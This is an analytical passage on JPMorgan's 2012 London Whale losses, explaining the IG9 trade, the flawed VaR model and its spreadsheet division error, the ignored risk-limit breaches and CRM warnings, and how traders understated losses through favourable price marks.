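This looked like a bargain to a fund, which could buy IG9 protection at the low price and, if it wanted to limit its risk, sell protection on other indices or on the individual companies in the basket. It would then profit when the prices came back into line. On 2 February, at an investment conference in New York, Boaz Weinstein of the hedge fund Saba Capital Management recommended buying ten-year IG9 protection. Press accounts later named BlueMountain Capital, BlueCrest Capital and several other funds on the same side of the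 trade, and another unit of JPMorgan was on that side too.

For the first few months the funds did badly. The CIO kept selling and the price stayed low, so investors who followed Weinstein's advice in February had losses by March. Each side was waiting for the other to give up. The funds had less money, but their bet only required the CIO to stop selling, which it would eventually have to do.

The CIO's size also made its trades easy to predict. A dealer who suspects a customer holds most of one side of a market knows which way the customer must trade to get out, and can raise the price before the order arrives. In an off-the-run series like IG9, too few others were trading to hide the CIO's orders.

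### The stop order

In March, the traders added about $40 billion of long-risk positions, according to the Senate subcommittee, equal to more than a third of the quarter's rise in net notional. The portfolio lost $550 million that month at the traders' own marks, the largest monthly loss of the quarter, compared with $69 million in February. By then a stress model had also projected an annual loss of $6.3 billion, which the CIO's head of market risk dismissed.

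On 23 March Drew ordered the traders to stop trading, a day after the portfolio broke the risk limit she considered most important. The order was correct but about two months late, and it did not make the portfolio any smaller. The CIO still held all the positions it had built since January. It had also been the largest seller in the IG9 market, so prices that had depended on its selling could now move back.

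Two weeks later the position became public. The Wall Street Journal told the CIO on 4 or 5 April that it would soon publish an article on Iksil, and on 6 April both it and Bloomberg ran stories about the London Whale. Funds that had guessed at the position could now be fairly sure of it. On 10 April, the first trading day after the stories, the portfolio lost $415 million, more than half its reported loss for the whole first quarter. Some of that loss probably came from earlier weeks, when the traders had marked the position too favourably, rather than from the publicity.

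### Taking the portfolio apart

The portfolio lost $1.6 billion between the start of the second quarter and 4 May, and its losses for the quarter reached $4.4 billion by the end of June. Worries about the euro area pushed up the price of default protection in May, which hurt the portfolio because it had sold so much of that protection. In the first quarter, by contrast, it had lost money because credit improved and the hedge lagged.

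The bank needed the rest of the year to close the positions. By June, according to press accounts, even BlueMountain was helping, buying contracts that JPMorgan needed and passing them on to the bank. In July the bank moved most of what remained from the CIO to the investment bank, whose dealers traded these contracts with customers every day and could find buyers more easily. Losses slowed sharply after the transfer.

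On the restated figures, the portfolio had lost $1.4 billion by the end of March, so more than three quarters of the final $6.2 billion loss came after the traders had stopped adding to it. Zeissler and colleagues attribute the escalation to other investors, who knew the size and composition of the holdings and traded against the bank. That must be part of the explanation, but the euro crisis would have hurt a portfolio with this much long risk even if nobody had known who owned it. No one has published a convincing estimate of how much each contributed. Both effects grew at least in proportion to the size of the position, so it matters less which was larger.

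The January estimate for selling 35 per cent of the portfolio was $516 million, which Drew had refused to pay. By the end of March the portfolio was about three times as large. Selling the same share would then have cost $1.6 billion if exit costs had risen only in line with the portfolio's size, about $2.8 billion on the square-root assumption, and about $4.9 billion on the harsher one. These estimates are crude, since the traders had added different contracts from the ones they started with and some may have been easier to sell.

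## The new value-at-risk model

In mid-January 2012, before the traders had made most of their trades, the CIO exceeded the VaR limit JPMorgan had set for it. Senior managers raised a limit for a few days instead of making the traders cut their positions, and on 30 January the bank adopted a new VaR model that halved the VaR figure for the same positions. The new model had serious faults, and the bank dropped it in May.

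### How the bank calculated VaR

JPMorgan used a variant of the ranking method. According to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank calculated what its current positions would have gained or lost on each of the last 264 trading days and averaged the worst 33 results. For example, if those 33 losses totalled $3,135 million, the VaR would be $95 million.

The average loss on the worst 33 of 264 days, or one day in eight, can estimate the loss that the portfolio should exceed on only one day in twenty, because the two figures nearly coincide if daily results follow the bell-shaped normal curve. The average then lies 1.647 standard deviations below the mean (a standard deviation measures how widely results spread), and the one-in-twenty threshold lies 1.645 below it. An average of 33 days is also steadier than a single ranked day, which can jump when an old result drops out of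 the sample. In most markets, extreme days are more common than the normal curve implies, which tends to make the average loss a little larger than the true threshold and the estimate slightly cautious.

A VaR figure depends on the positions, the past market moves the bank feeds in, and the formulas it uses to reprice the positions after each move. Selling positions lowers VaR by lowering the risk, but a new model changes the inputs or the formulas, so VaR can fall while the risk stays the same or grows.

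VaR also affects RWA. Under the Basel rules for trading books, a bank calculates VaR over ten days at 99 per cent confidence, multiplies it by at least three to get the capital required, and multiplies that by 12.5 to get RWA. If a new model lowers this VaR by $10 million, RWA falls by at least $375 million, provided the regulator accepts the model for capital purposes. A lower VaR could therefore help the CIO meet its trading limit and make the RWA cut that Dimon and Braunstein had ordered.

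### From the breach to the new model

In a December 2011 email, the CIO planned to reduce its RWA by $13 billion, with $7 billion of that coming from changes to models. More than half of the planned reduction therefore involved no sales. (The $7 billion covered several models, including the stress model behind the CRM, and VaR was only one of them.)

The CIO's VaR limit was $95 million and the limit for the whole bank was $125 million. One unit's limit can be this close to the bank's because losses in one part of a bank often coincide with gains in another, which normally makes the bank's VaR smaller than the sum of its units' VaRs. On 16 January the CIO exceeded its own limit and pushed the bank over the bankwide limit. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a Yale case study on the bank's risk limits, describes the CIO as over its limit for four days in a row and attributes this to Iksil's positions.

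Managers usually respond to a breach by reducing the positions. They can also raise the limit if they decide that the extra risk is worth taking, or correct the measurement if they have good evidence that it is wrong. The CIO's managers relied on changing the measurement. Senior managers received an internal email saying that a better model was close to approval and would cut the CIO's VaR by 44 per cent, to $57 million, on the positions of 18 January. Dimon and Hogan then approved a bankwide limit of $140 million that was due to expire at the end of the month.

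The traders kept adding positions in the meantime. By late January the CIO's VaR had reached $132 million, more than the normal limit for the entire bank. On 30 January the Model Review Group, the staff who checked JPMorgan's models before use, approved the new model. The CIO's VaR fell to $66 million, although the traders had not closed any positions to reduce it.

The amount of risk a VaR limit allows depends on the model used to calculate VaR. If a new model halves the VaR of the same positions, the bank has to halve the limit to allow the same risk. That would have reduced the CIO's limit to $47.5 million, and the CIO would have been as far over its limit on 30 January as it had been the day before.

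CIO staff proposed lowering the limit to $70 million. This was close to the new reading of $66 million, so it would have left the traders little room to add risk. But it was equivalent to about $140 million on the old model, so it would have permitted all the added risk that had caused the breach. The bank instead left the limit at $95 million, which allowed the traders to take about 44 per cent more risk, as measured by the new model, before reaching it.

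### How the CIO built and ran the model

The Task Force described Hagan, who designed the model, as a "London-based quantitative expert, mathematician and model developer" who had previously worked at a company that built analytical models (quoted in Kwak, 2013, *The Importance of Excel*). But he had never designed a VaR model, and the Task Force found that he had asked for more support than he received. He also worked with the traders whose risk the model would measure, and the CIO relied on him to both build and run the model.

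The calculation ran through a chain of Excel spreadsheets. Staff had to complete them by hand each day, in the Task Force's words, "by a process of copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another". A person could paste yesterday's prices over today's, or miss the last row of a column, and still get a plausible answer. Staff also changed formulas and code often, without adequate checks.

The model also understated the volatility of contracts that rarely traded. For many tranches, the CIO's data showed the same price for several days running because nobody had a new one, and the model treated the price as unchanged on those days. CIO staff tried to estimate the missing moves from similar contracts that traded more often, but the Task Force found that they did this inconsistently.

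The Model Review Group noticed some of the problems. It considered the manual process prone to error and approved the model on the condition that the CIO automate it. The CIO never did, and nobody from the group or the CIO's risk staff checked whether it had. The model also relied on a component that the group had not tested.

The most important omission was back-testing, in which a bank compares a model's VaR with each day's actual gain or loss and counts the days when the loss exceeds the VaR. A sound 95 per cent model should produce about 12 or 13 such days in a year of 250 trading days. The Model Review Group compared VaR with actual results on only some of the days in a two-month period, after Hagan said the CIO lacked the position data for a longer test.

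A test of that length can catch only a very bad model. Suppose losses exceed the VaR on one day in ten, twice as often as they should. Over 40 independent days, there is still a 22 per cent chance of seeing no more than two exceptions, the number a perfect model would produce on average. The group also tested the model on a smaller book than the one the traders were about to build.

### Dividing by the sum

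The best-known fault was in one formula. To simulate past market moves, the model used daily percentage changes in various rates, including hazard rates, which are the default probabilities implied by the price of protection. According to the appendix to the Task Force's report, Hagan meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum.

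If a rate moves from 100 to 110, the change is 10 and the average is 105, so the intended answer is 10/105, or 9.5 per cent. The formula instead divided by the sum, 210, which gives 4.8 per cent. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the formula halved every change.

(Dividing by the average was a reasonable choice. If a rate rises from 100 to 110 and falls back again, the ordinary method gives a rise of 10 per cent and a fall of 9.1 per cent. Dividing by the average gives 9.5 per cent both ways.)

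*How to Keep Your Spreadsheets Out of the Headlines* (Campbell, 2016), an article for actuaries, concludes that the error put the volatility measure off by a factor of two and led to a significant understatement of risk. The CIO's VaR also fell by half on 30 January, but this does not establish that the formula caused the whole drop.

The Task Force was more careful, saying that the error had probably halved the volatility and lowered the VaR by an amount it could not determine. It did not know when the error had entered the spreadsheet or whether it affected every instrument, and it expected changes in the correlation estimates to offset part of the effect.

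The uncertainty about which instruments were affected matters for a hedged book, because an error that makes individual positions look safer can make the whole book look riskier if it affects only some of them. Suppose that on one day in the historical sample, one side of the book loses $50 million and the other gains $50 million. If the formula halves both moves, the simulated result is still zero. If it halves only the gain, the model shows a $25 million loss that never happened.

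### Whether the old model was too cautious

Hagan defended the change by arguing that the old model had overstated the risk. He told Senate investigators that no daily loss had exceeded the old VaR over a year. If each day had independently had a 5 per cent chance of such a loss, the chance of none in 250 trading days would have been 0.95^250, or about 3 in a million.

The assumption of independence is not strictly true, because bad days in markets tend to cluster. Clustering makes a year without exceptions more likely than the simple calculation suggests. But it is a poor explanation for 2011, because the euro crisis made credit markets turbulent in the second half of that year. So Hagan was very probably right that the old model overstated the risk of the old portfolio.

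His evidence is a much weaker guide to what the right number was. A year without exceptions would have had at least a 5 per cent chance if the daily chance of a loss above the old VaR was 1.2 per cent or less. On the normal curve, a threshold with a 1.2 per cent chance of being exceeded is about 37 per cent higher than one with a 5 per cent chance. The year without exceptions therefore supports cutting the old figure by roughly a quarter or more. It sets no upper bound on the cut, because it would be just as unsurprising if the correct figure were half the old one or a tenth of it. To choose among these, the bank had to compare the new model's figures with actual daily losses over a long period, which it had not done.

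The clean year also came from the 2011 book, which the traders tripled over the next three months. A model can be accurate for each side of a hedged book and badly wrong about the two together, so even a long and successful back-test on the 2011 positions would have been weak evidence about the positions of March 2012.

### The readings in April

After its first-quarter results, JPMorgan recalculated the CIO's VaR with the old model. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* puts first-quarter VaR at $67 million under the new model and $129 million under the old one. The gap had widened by 6 April.

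| Positions | Old model | New model | New figure as a share of the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January | About $102 million | $57 million (estimate) | 56% |
| End of January | $132 million | $66 million | 50% |
| First-quarter average | $129 million | $67 million | 52% |
| 6 April | $192 million | $68 million | 35% |

Between the end of January and 6 April, VaR rose by 45 per cent on the old model but by only 3 per cent on the new one. The traders added an enormous amount of notional in that time. Some of it offset existing positions, so VaR did not need to rise in proportion, but an increase of 3 per cent is hard to believe. MSCI, a company that sells risk models to investors, concluded soon after the loss became public that the CIO had scaled up its risk "in a way the new model did not capture".

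The April figures also show that the division error cannot explain the whole gap. If it had halved the VaR exactly, correcting it would have raised the new model's figure for 6 April from $68 million to $136 million, still well below the old model's $192 million. Either other faults lowered the new model's VaR further, or the old model overstated the risk of these positions, as Hagan believed it had in 2011.

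On 10 April the CIO reported a loss of about $400 million for the day (the final figure was $415 million). This was about six times the new model's VaR and twice the old model's. If daily gains and losses followed a normal distribution, a loss of twice the 95 per cent VaR should occur about once in eight years, and one of six times the VaR should never occur.

This comparison is weaker evidence against the new model than it seems, because VaR covers a single day's market movement and part of the 10 April loss had built up earlier, while the traders were using marks that were too favourable. The $660 million that JPMorgan later moved back into the first quarter exceeds the entire 10 April loss, so the true loss that day could in principle have been within even the new model's VaR. London's markets had also been closed for Easter since the previous Thursday, so the reported loss may have covered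 more than a normal day's movement. The bank has not published a breakdown that would settle the question.

The second quarter as a whole gives a cleaner test, because JPMorgan's reported loss of $4,409 million already excludes the $660 million it moved back to the first quarter. The loss averaged $70 million a day over 63 trading days. The new model had implied that the portfolio should lose at least $68 million on only one day in twenty.

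Even a perfect VaR model would have had trouble estimating the risk that quarter. The model used the past year's prices, which could not reflect what would happen once other traders knew the CIO's positions and the CIO had stopped supporting prices with its own trades. Some of the losses would also have exceeded the old model's estimate of $192 million, although that figure was well above the daily average. Even without the 10 April loss, there is strong evidence that the new model was wrong. The bank itself reported the division error and the stale prices, and the model's VaR barely moved while the portfolio tripled.

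### Why the bank adopted it

The new model was faulty, but it may still have been an honest attempt to improve on the old one. Hagan started work on it in 2011, months before the CIO broke its limit. Credit portfolios were becoming more complex, and new Basel rules would require banks to model their trading books in more detail. When an analyst asked about the change on the May 2012 conference call, Dimon said that "there are constant changes and updates to models". MSCI accepted this and added that any other answer would have been more worrying, since models have to change as markets and trading do.

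Hagan seems to have sincerely believed that the old model was too cautious, and he had reasonable evidence for it. Nobody has shown that he introduced the division error deliberately. Someone trying to falsify the VaR would probably have chosen an error that was harder to find than dividing by a sum instead of an average.

The case that the bank wanted a lower number rests mostly on other people's actions. The CIO counted on savings from model changes in its December plan, before the Model Review Group had approved the VaR model. The message to senior managers about the breach included the expected 44 per cent reduction in VaR. The group approved the model just before the temporary limit expired. The Task Force found some evidence that the CIO's pressure for a quick decision made the reviewers more willing to overlook the operational flaws.

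In *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit*, the trade publication Risk.net reported that the Senate investigation's main findings put capital measures at the centre of the CIO's efforts to free up its traders. The Senate staff saw the VaR change as part of a wider attempt to lower risk figures by altering models, and the December plan supports that view.

The managers quickly adopted the new model, which gave the traders more room under the limit, but they never reset the limit to match. If the purpose had been only to measure risk more accurately, the bank would have needed to decide how much risk it wanted the CIO to take on the new scale. CIO staff raised this question and the bank left it unanswered. This could have been negligence, since adjusting a limit that nobody is breaking rarely seems urgent.

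The CIO probably began developing the model for more than one reason, including a wish for a better estimate. But the bank's decision to put it into use at the end of January, when data entry was still manual and little back-testing had been done, is difficult to explain without the breach of the VaR limit. The CIO pressed the reviewers to hurry, which it probably would not have done if the new model had raised its VaR by 44 per cent instead of lowering it.

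### Whether it caused the loss

The spreadsheet error has become the most popular explanation for the London Whale, perhaps because it is easy to understand. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* partly blamed Excel, and Fortune's *Damn Excel* (2013) joked that investigators should really be questioning Bill Gates. A 2013 news report that the campaign group Better Markets reproduced in *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* described the loss as "fueled by the adoption of a formula that understated risks".

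Within days of the first announcement, *JP Morgan's 'London whale' losses spark VAR debate*, another article in Risk.net, reported that risk specialists disagreed about whether VaR had contributed to the losses.

The CIO's managers approved the larger trades four days before the new VaR model came into use, chiefly to avoid the cost of selling. The positions would have lost the same amount whatever VaR the bank had calculated for them.

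The new model could have increased the loss only by allowing the positions to grow. On 6 April the old model gave a VaR of $192 million, about twice the CIO's limit of $95 million. If the bank had kept the old model and enforced the limit, the traders could have held only about half as much risk. The loss would then have been about half as large if it had fallen in line with VaR, and smaller still if the cost of closing the positions grew faster than their size. On these assumptions, the change of model accounts for at least $3 billion of the $6.2 billion loss.

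That estimate assumes the bank would have enforced the limit, but its behaviour in January suggests otherwise. When the old model showed a breach, Dimon and Hogan raised the bankwide limit and the traders kept adding positions. In the following weeks the CIO also broke risk limits that did not depend on the VaR model and continued trading. Under the old model, managers might have granted one temporary increase after another.

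Still, each extension would have required someone senior to approve a higher limit. A request in March to let the CIO run twice its normal VaR might have led Hogan or Dimon to ask what the traders were doing, and the March trades were among the most damaging. The new model removed the need for such a request. MSCI similarly wrote that the model, as a control tool, might have created undesirable incentives. The traders could add positions that raised the real risk without using much of their limit.

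The change of model probably made the loss larger, but nobody can calculate by how much, because that depends on what the bank's managers would have done about a breach. The evidence that the division error contributed is weaker. Correcting it might at most have doubled the new VaR, to about $132 million at the end of January. That would have put the CIO back in breach, and its managers had already decided to deal with the breach by changing the model.

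### The return to the old model

The large losses in April led JPMorgan's reviewers to re-examine the model. They found enough problems that the bank stopped using it and returned to the old one in its quarterly report of 10 May. The reviewers discovered the division error only after that decision. The bank changed the model for these positions again later in 2012 and once more in early 2013, when it was using at least its fourth model since January 2012, according to the report that Better Markets reproduced. The bank described the effect of the 2013 change on the investment bank's average VaR as insignificant.

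In January 2013, JPMorgan Chase announced that the board's review committee had recommended giving the directors responsible for risk policy more systematic reports on model approvals and significant breaches of limits. American regulators had told banks in 2011 that the people who check a model should be independent of those who build and use it.

Investors learned of the January change only when the bank reversed it. On 13 April JPMorgan had published its first-quarter results, and Braunstein took part in a call with analysts to discuss them. The release gave the CIO's VaR, and a footnote listed the kinds of positions the figure covered, but neither mentioned that the bank had calculated it with a new model. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale F* (Zeissler, Girardi and Metrick, 2014) examines the call in light of the bank's disclosure duties.

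American securities rules require a company that publishes VaR figures in its quarterly and annual reports to explain material changes to the model. It is less clear that this duty applied to JPMorgan's April earnings release, which came several weeks before the quarterly report was due. By the time JPMorgan filed that report, it had returned to the old model and disclosed the higher figure.

The omission mattered most to anyone comparing one year with the next. The April release showed a VaR of $67 million for the CIO, against $60 million in the first quarter of 2011. GlobalCapital understood that the bank had recalculated the 2011 figure with the new model and got the same number, though the bank may simply have carried the old number over. Either way, the release showed an increase of 12 per cent, while under the old model the CIO's VaR had more than doubled in a year, to $129 million.

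## The other risk limits and what became of their warnings

The new VaR model brought the CIO back under its VaR limit on 30 January. The unit also had four other kinds of limit or alert that did not depend on that model, and it had breached all of them by the end of April.

CS01 is the amount that a set of credit positions gains or loses if every credit spread rises by one basis point. A related measure, credit spread widening 10 per cent (CSW10%), is the gain or loss if every spread rises by a tenth of its current level, so an index at 100 basis points goes to 110 and one at 500 goes to 550. The stress loss limit capped what the unit could lose in imagined crises far worse than the ordinary bad days that VaR covers. Stop-loss advisories alerted managers when recent losses passed a set amount, but did not oblige anyone to sell. They relied on the traders' own marks, so a trader who understated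 a loss could delay the alert.

### More than 330 breaches

The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's limits and advisories between January and April 2012, or about four per working day. There were far fewer separate problems, because a limit that stays broken for a month can be counted as a new breach every day.

The CS01 breach lasted longest and grew most. In January the CIO was 100 per cent over this limit, or at twice the permitted exposure. The excess reached 270 per cent in early February and more than 1,000 per cent in mid-April, when exposure was over eleven times the limit. CS01 therefore rose more than fivefold from January, while the portfolio's net notional roughly tripled. The two would have risen at a similar rate if the traders had added equally to both sides of the book, so the difference suggests that they added more to one side.

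The breach notices went to the traders, the CIO's managers and risk staff, and managers elsewhere in the bank. JPMorgan's regulator also received risk reports and did not react. According to the Senate report, the recipients mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. When Weiland, the CIO's head of market risk, wrote to Drew in February about the CS01 breach, she replied that she did not remember the limit and thought it was out of date. The traders continued trading for more than a month afterwards.

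Drew reacted very differently to the CSW10% limit. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, the breach of this limit on 22 March led her to stop trading the next day. So the CIO's managers could act on a limit within a day when they believed in it.

### Why CS01 was easy to dismiss

The CIO's risk staff had a reasonable argument for preferring the 10 per cent measure to CS01. CS01 measures the effect of every spread rising by one basis point, but high-yield spreads usually move much more than investment-grade spreads. It therefore understates how well a small high-yield position can hedge a large investment-grade one.

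For example, in the invented book used earlier, each basis point is worth $5 million on the long investment-grade position and $1 million on the short high-yield position. The investment-grade spread starts at 100 basis points and the high-yield spread at 500.

| Invented book | Loss if all spreads rise 1 basis point | Loss if all spreads rise 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Original positions | $4 million | Zero |
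| Both positions ten times as large | $40 million | Zero |
| Long position doubled, short position unchanged | $9 million | $50 million |

On the original positions, CS01 shows a risk that the trader has hedged, as long as spreads move in proportion. But the 10 per cent measure still gives zero if the trader makes the whole book ten times as large. That measure also assumes the five-to-one ratio on which the hedge depends, and the ratio was failing in the first quarter. CS01 measured the size of the portfolio's risk fairly well, although it was a poor measure of its direction. If the CIO wanted to disregard CS01, it needed some other limit on size.

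The last row also helps explain the breach of 22 March. The 10 per cent measure shows a loss when the long side has outgrown the short side. By late March, the traders had added so many long-risk positions that the CIO would lose more than its limit allowed if credit worsened moderately.

### The missing concentration limits

A concentration limit caps how much of one instrument a trader may hold, often based on the instrument's normal trading volume. Suppose $2 billion of an index series trades on a typical day, and a trader can account for a fifth of this without moving the price much. A bank that wants to be able to exit within ten days would cap the position at $4 billion. A $40 billion position would take 100 days to exit, no matter what it was hedging or how low its VaR was.

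JPMorgan's investment bank had concentration limits for the instruments that the CIO traded, but the CIO itself had none. The bank's Task Force also found that the CIO's limits applied to the whole unit, and that there were no limits on size or type of asset specifically for the Synthetic Credit Portfolio.

The gap probably dates from when the CIO mostly bought government bonds and other highly rated debt, much of which even JPMorgan could sell easily because the markets were so large. The bank did not close the gap when the portfolio grew. A concentration limit is harder to dispute than the CIO's other measures because it requires no assumption about correlations and no long price history. The traders could have partly avoided a limit on IG9 by selling protection on other series, but they would have run into limits on those series too, and the size of their positions hurt them most in IG9.

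### The $6.3 billion figure

The Comprehensive Risk Measure (CRM) estimates how much a credit portfolio could lose in a year under severe stress, at 99 per cent confidence. It came from Basel 2.5, a package of capital rules for banks' trading books that regulators wrote after the financial crisis. In the Risk.net article *JP Morgan and the CRM*, Watt draws on interviews with ten traders, risk managers and analysts, and treats the measure as essential to understanding how a simple hedge became a complex bet on the relationship between credit spreads. The rules were not due to apply to American banks until the start of 2013, but JPMorgan had been sending CRM results to its business units since 2011.

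The bank used the CRM to calculate RWA, not to control risk from day to day, according to a letter Senator Levin wrote to bank regulators (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013). This helps explain why the CIO treated a high reading as a capital problem. The CRM charge is multiplied by 12.5 to calculate RWA, so a CRM of $6.3 billion would add almost $79 billion of RWA if it persisted, nearly twice the portfolio's December average of $40.3 billion. Lowering the CRM by $800 million through a change of method would cut RWA by $10 billion without the $516 million cost of selling positions.

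The bank also wanted to buy back more shares, which added to the pressure. In a December 2011 email quoted in the letter, Drew linked the request for RWA cuts to the bank's submission for the Federal Reserve's annual capital review.

For several weeks in early 2012 the CIO received no CRM results. On 2 March it received a result of $6.3 billion for its positions of 22 February. The CRM had more than tripled in less than seven weeks. Weiland wrote that day that the numbers looked like "garbage", and that a loss on this scale was "difficult for us to imagine".

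C. S. Venkatakrishnan, who headed the quantitative research staff responsible for the model, replied on 7 March that the rise was mainly the result of the CIO's own trading. The unit had added $33 billion of credit derivatives over the period, an increase of about two thirds on the portfolio's net notional of $51 billion at the end of December. An increase of that size could triple the risk because adding to only one side of a hedged book can raise its risk far more than its size, as doubling the long position did in the invented book.

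Macris, who ran the London office, wrote to colleagues, "We need to win on the methodology". He had already decided which side needed to win, whereas a manager who was unsure which calculation of the CRM was right would have wanted to find out. Taken alone, though, the remark could be an ordinary one from a manager who thinks another department has made a mistake. The CIO's own calculation gave a much lower result, and its staff may have believed in it.

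### Sorting trades between two models

Hagan, who had built the new VaR model, then suggested a way to lower the capital requirement without settling the argument. He proposed dividing the trades between Basel 2.5's two main models for credit positions of this kind in whatever way produced the lowest total. The CRM covers tranches and the contracts that hedge them. The Incremental Risk Charge covers other credit positions, and estimates what they could lose in a year from defaults and downgrades. An index position could plausibly belong in either group, since a trader may hold it to hedge a tranche or for its own sake.

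Suppose a tranche would lose $600 million in the CRM's stressed year, one index position would lose $400 million and another would gain $600 million. With all three in the CRM, the charge is $400 million. The bank then moves the losing index position to the other model, which charges only $100 million for it because few of its companies are likely to default. The remaining two positions cancel, so the total charge falls from $400 million to $100 million. The bank still owns exactly the same three contracts. (The real rules set a minimum for the CRM, so it could not fall to zero.)

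Hagan's idea had some justification. Staff had to put each index position in one group or the other, the rules left room for judgement, and banks look for the cheapest treatment the rules allow, much as taxpayers do. But the rules group a hedge with the tranche it protects because the two offset each other. If staff choose the grouping by its effect on the total, the total becomes a poor guide to the portfolio. The CIO and the bank's model staff eventually compromised on how to treat the positions.

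On 30 March, a week after Drew ordered trading to stop, Macris sent colleagues a "crisis action plan" for the portfolio. The plan still aimed to meet the RWA target for the end of June, and included a warning against overtrading that might lead to "an uncertain RWA result".

### Whether the CRM predicted the loss

The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion, almost exactly the CRM figure that Weiland had dismissed. The letter from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs presents this as the best example of a bank model that accurately predicted losses. Weiland testified in March 2013 that the figure had proved accurate.

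The match is mostly a coincidence. The CRM estimates a loss that the portfolio should exceed in only one year in 100, and the model's central estimate for the year would have been far lower. The CRM was probably too low, because if it was right, the bank was very unlucky to lose about that much by the end of September, in a year with no general credit crisis.

The CRM figure was also for the portfolio of 22 February, before the traders added about $40 billion of long-risk positions in March. The same model would probably have given a higher figure for the portfolio that lost the money. Much of the loss came from the cost of getting out of an enormous position after other traders had learned of it. A model that estimates defaults and market moves for a portfolio over a year does not capture that cost well, so even if its estimate had matched the loss, the match would have been partly a coincidence.

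The result of the comparison also depends on its date. On 10 May, when JPMorgan announced a loss of slightly over $2 billion, the same CRM figure would have seemed to overstate the loss threefold.

The rise in the CRM is much better evidence than its level. A model with a bad assumption may give figures that are consistently too high or too low, but comparing its figures from two dates can still be useful if the model and its data stay the same. The CRM more than tripled while the CIO was under orders to reduce risk. The CIO had also expected its new long positions to lower RWA, and the figure that arrived on 2 March was evidence that they were not doing so.

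The letter adds that the warning came early enough to prevent the very large trades of the second half of March. This is correct whether or not the $6.3 billion was a forecast. A halt in early March would have reduced the loss but not prevented it, because the bank would still have held the positions the traders added in January and February.

### What the CIO could have done with a disputed figure

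The staff who doubted the measures had some good reasons. The CRM was new, no US regulator yet required it, and its results had just jumped after a gap of several weeks, which is often a sign of bad data. CS01 did not account for how credit spreads usually move. The measures also conflicted in the first quarter, when CS01 and the CRM rose steeply while the new VaR hardly changed. If a risk manager had ordered the traders to sell every time any measure rose, many false alarms would have cost the bank money.

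But the CIO's staff mostly examined high risk readings closely and let low ones pass. They attacked the CRM, which specialists outside the unit had built, but supported a VaR model that depended on copying and pasting between spreadsheets. The readings they accepted were therefore bound to be too low on average, even if every objection was sincere.

Weiland found a $6 billion loss hard to imagine, but it would have taken only a few minutes to check what could cause one. If the $33 billion of new positions were mostly long risk and behaved like a five-year index contract, they would lose about $16.5 million for each basis point that spreads rose. North American investment-grade spreads had risen by about 200 basis points between the end of 2007 and November 2008. A repeat would have cost $3.3 billion on the new positions alone, before any gains on the high-yield protection. The rest of the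 portfolio might have offset this loss or added to it, but the CIO could not reasonably have called a loss of several billion dollars unimaginable after this check.

The bank could then have run the early January positions through the version of the model that produced the February figure, to separate the effect of the trades from any fault in the model. If the result was close to the original January reading, the positions had caused the increase. If it was also around $6 billion, the model or its data had changed, and Weiland's suspicion would have been justified. Venkatakrishnan's staff had already attributed most of the rise to the positions, so the CIO needed a specific reason to reject that explanation.

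Someone outside the CIO should have made the final decision, because the unit's managers had a capital target to meet and wanted a low number. Until then, the safest course was to stop adding positions and use the higher figure. A pause would probably have exposed some losses, because the traders' own selling was supporting the price of IG9. But those losses would have come whenever the traders stopped, and a two-week pause in early March would have stopped the position from growing while the bank checked whether the number was wrong.

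## How losses were understated in the daily prices

Drew and the rest of the bank relied on daily loss figures that the London traders calculated themselves. From late January 2012 those figures were too low, because the traders stopped valuing the portfolio at the middle of the quoted prices and chose prices that made its losses look smaller. The CIO's managers had approved the trades, but the traders were concealing the losses on them.

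### Choosing a price from a range of quotes

American accounting rules define the fair value of a derivative as the price a firm would receive to sell it, or pay to get rid of it, in an orderly transaction that day. Credit derivatives trade much less often than shares in a large company, so on many days there is no recent trade to look up. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale B* (Zeissler and Metrick, 2019) lists the sources a firm can use instead: index companies such as Markit, independent price-reporting services, and quotes from individual dealers.

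A dealer's buying and selling prices form a range, and many quotes are only "indicative", meaning the dealer does not have to trade at them. Under the accounting rules, a firm must use the price in the range that best represents fair value, but it may instead use the midpoint without having to justify that choice.

Many firms choose the midpoint because the buyer and the seller of a contract then arrive at the same value, so one side's gain equals the other's loss. Using the midpoint also takes the choice of value away from the trader, who may earn a bigger bonus if the result looks better.

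To see how much the choice of price matters, suppose a trader has sold protection on an index at a spread of 90 basis points, and the position gains or loses $9 million for every basis point the spread moves. Dealers now quote 100 to 104 basis points.

| Mark in the invented example | Spread | Loss shown |
|---|---|---|
| End of the range that favours the trader | 100 | $90 million |
| Midpoint | 102 | $108 million |
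| Price of buying the protection back | 104 | $126 million |

The position shows $18 million less loss at the favourable end, 100, than at the midpoint. But the trader cannot close it at 100, because closing it means buying protection, for which dealers charge 104. At 100, the trader can only sell more protection, which makes the position bigger. Even the midpoint understates the loss somewhat, and some banks deduct a reserve for the cost of closing the position.

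The understatement is half the width of the range multiplied by the value of a basis point, or 2 × $9 million = $18 million. It doubles if the position doubles, and doubles again if the range widens from 4 basis points to 8. Dealers tend to quote wider ranges when markets are unsettled, so a trader often has the most room to hide losses at the times when they occur.

A hedged book leaves even more room to understate losses. Suppose the same trader has also bought protection on another index, again worth $9 million per basis point and quoted 4 basis points wide. If both spreads rise by one basis point, the gain on one position cancels the loss on the other. But the trader can still mark the protection sold at the low end of its range and the protection bought at the high end, and the two understatements add up to $36 million on a book that appears to have almost no net risk. The CIO had very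 large positions in both bought and sold protection.

### From midpoints to "realistic" levels

Under its 2006 approval document, the CIO was to use the investment bank's valuation systems. The investment bank marked its positions at midpoints from Markit and from Totem, a Markit service that covers tranches. By 2012 the CIO's traders were making their own estimates, usually from the quotes of the dealers they traded with most. Their argument was that these dealers would have to take the positions if the CIO sold. But this practice let the traders choose both whose quotes to use and where to set their marks within the quoted ranges.

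At the end of each day in London, Grout marked every position under Iksil's guidance, worked out the profit or loss, and sent the result to New York with a short explanation of the day's market. The number went into a report for 20 CIO employees, including Drew, and from there into the whole bank's accounts.

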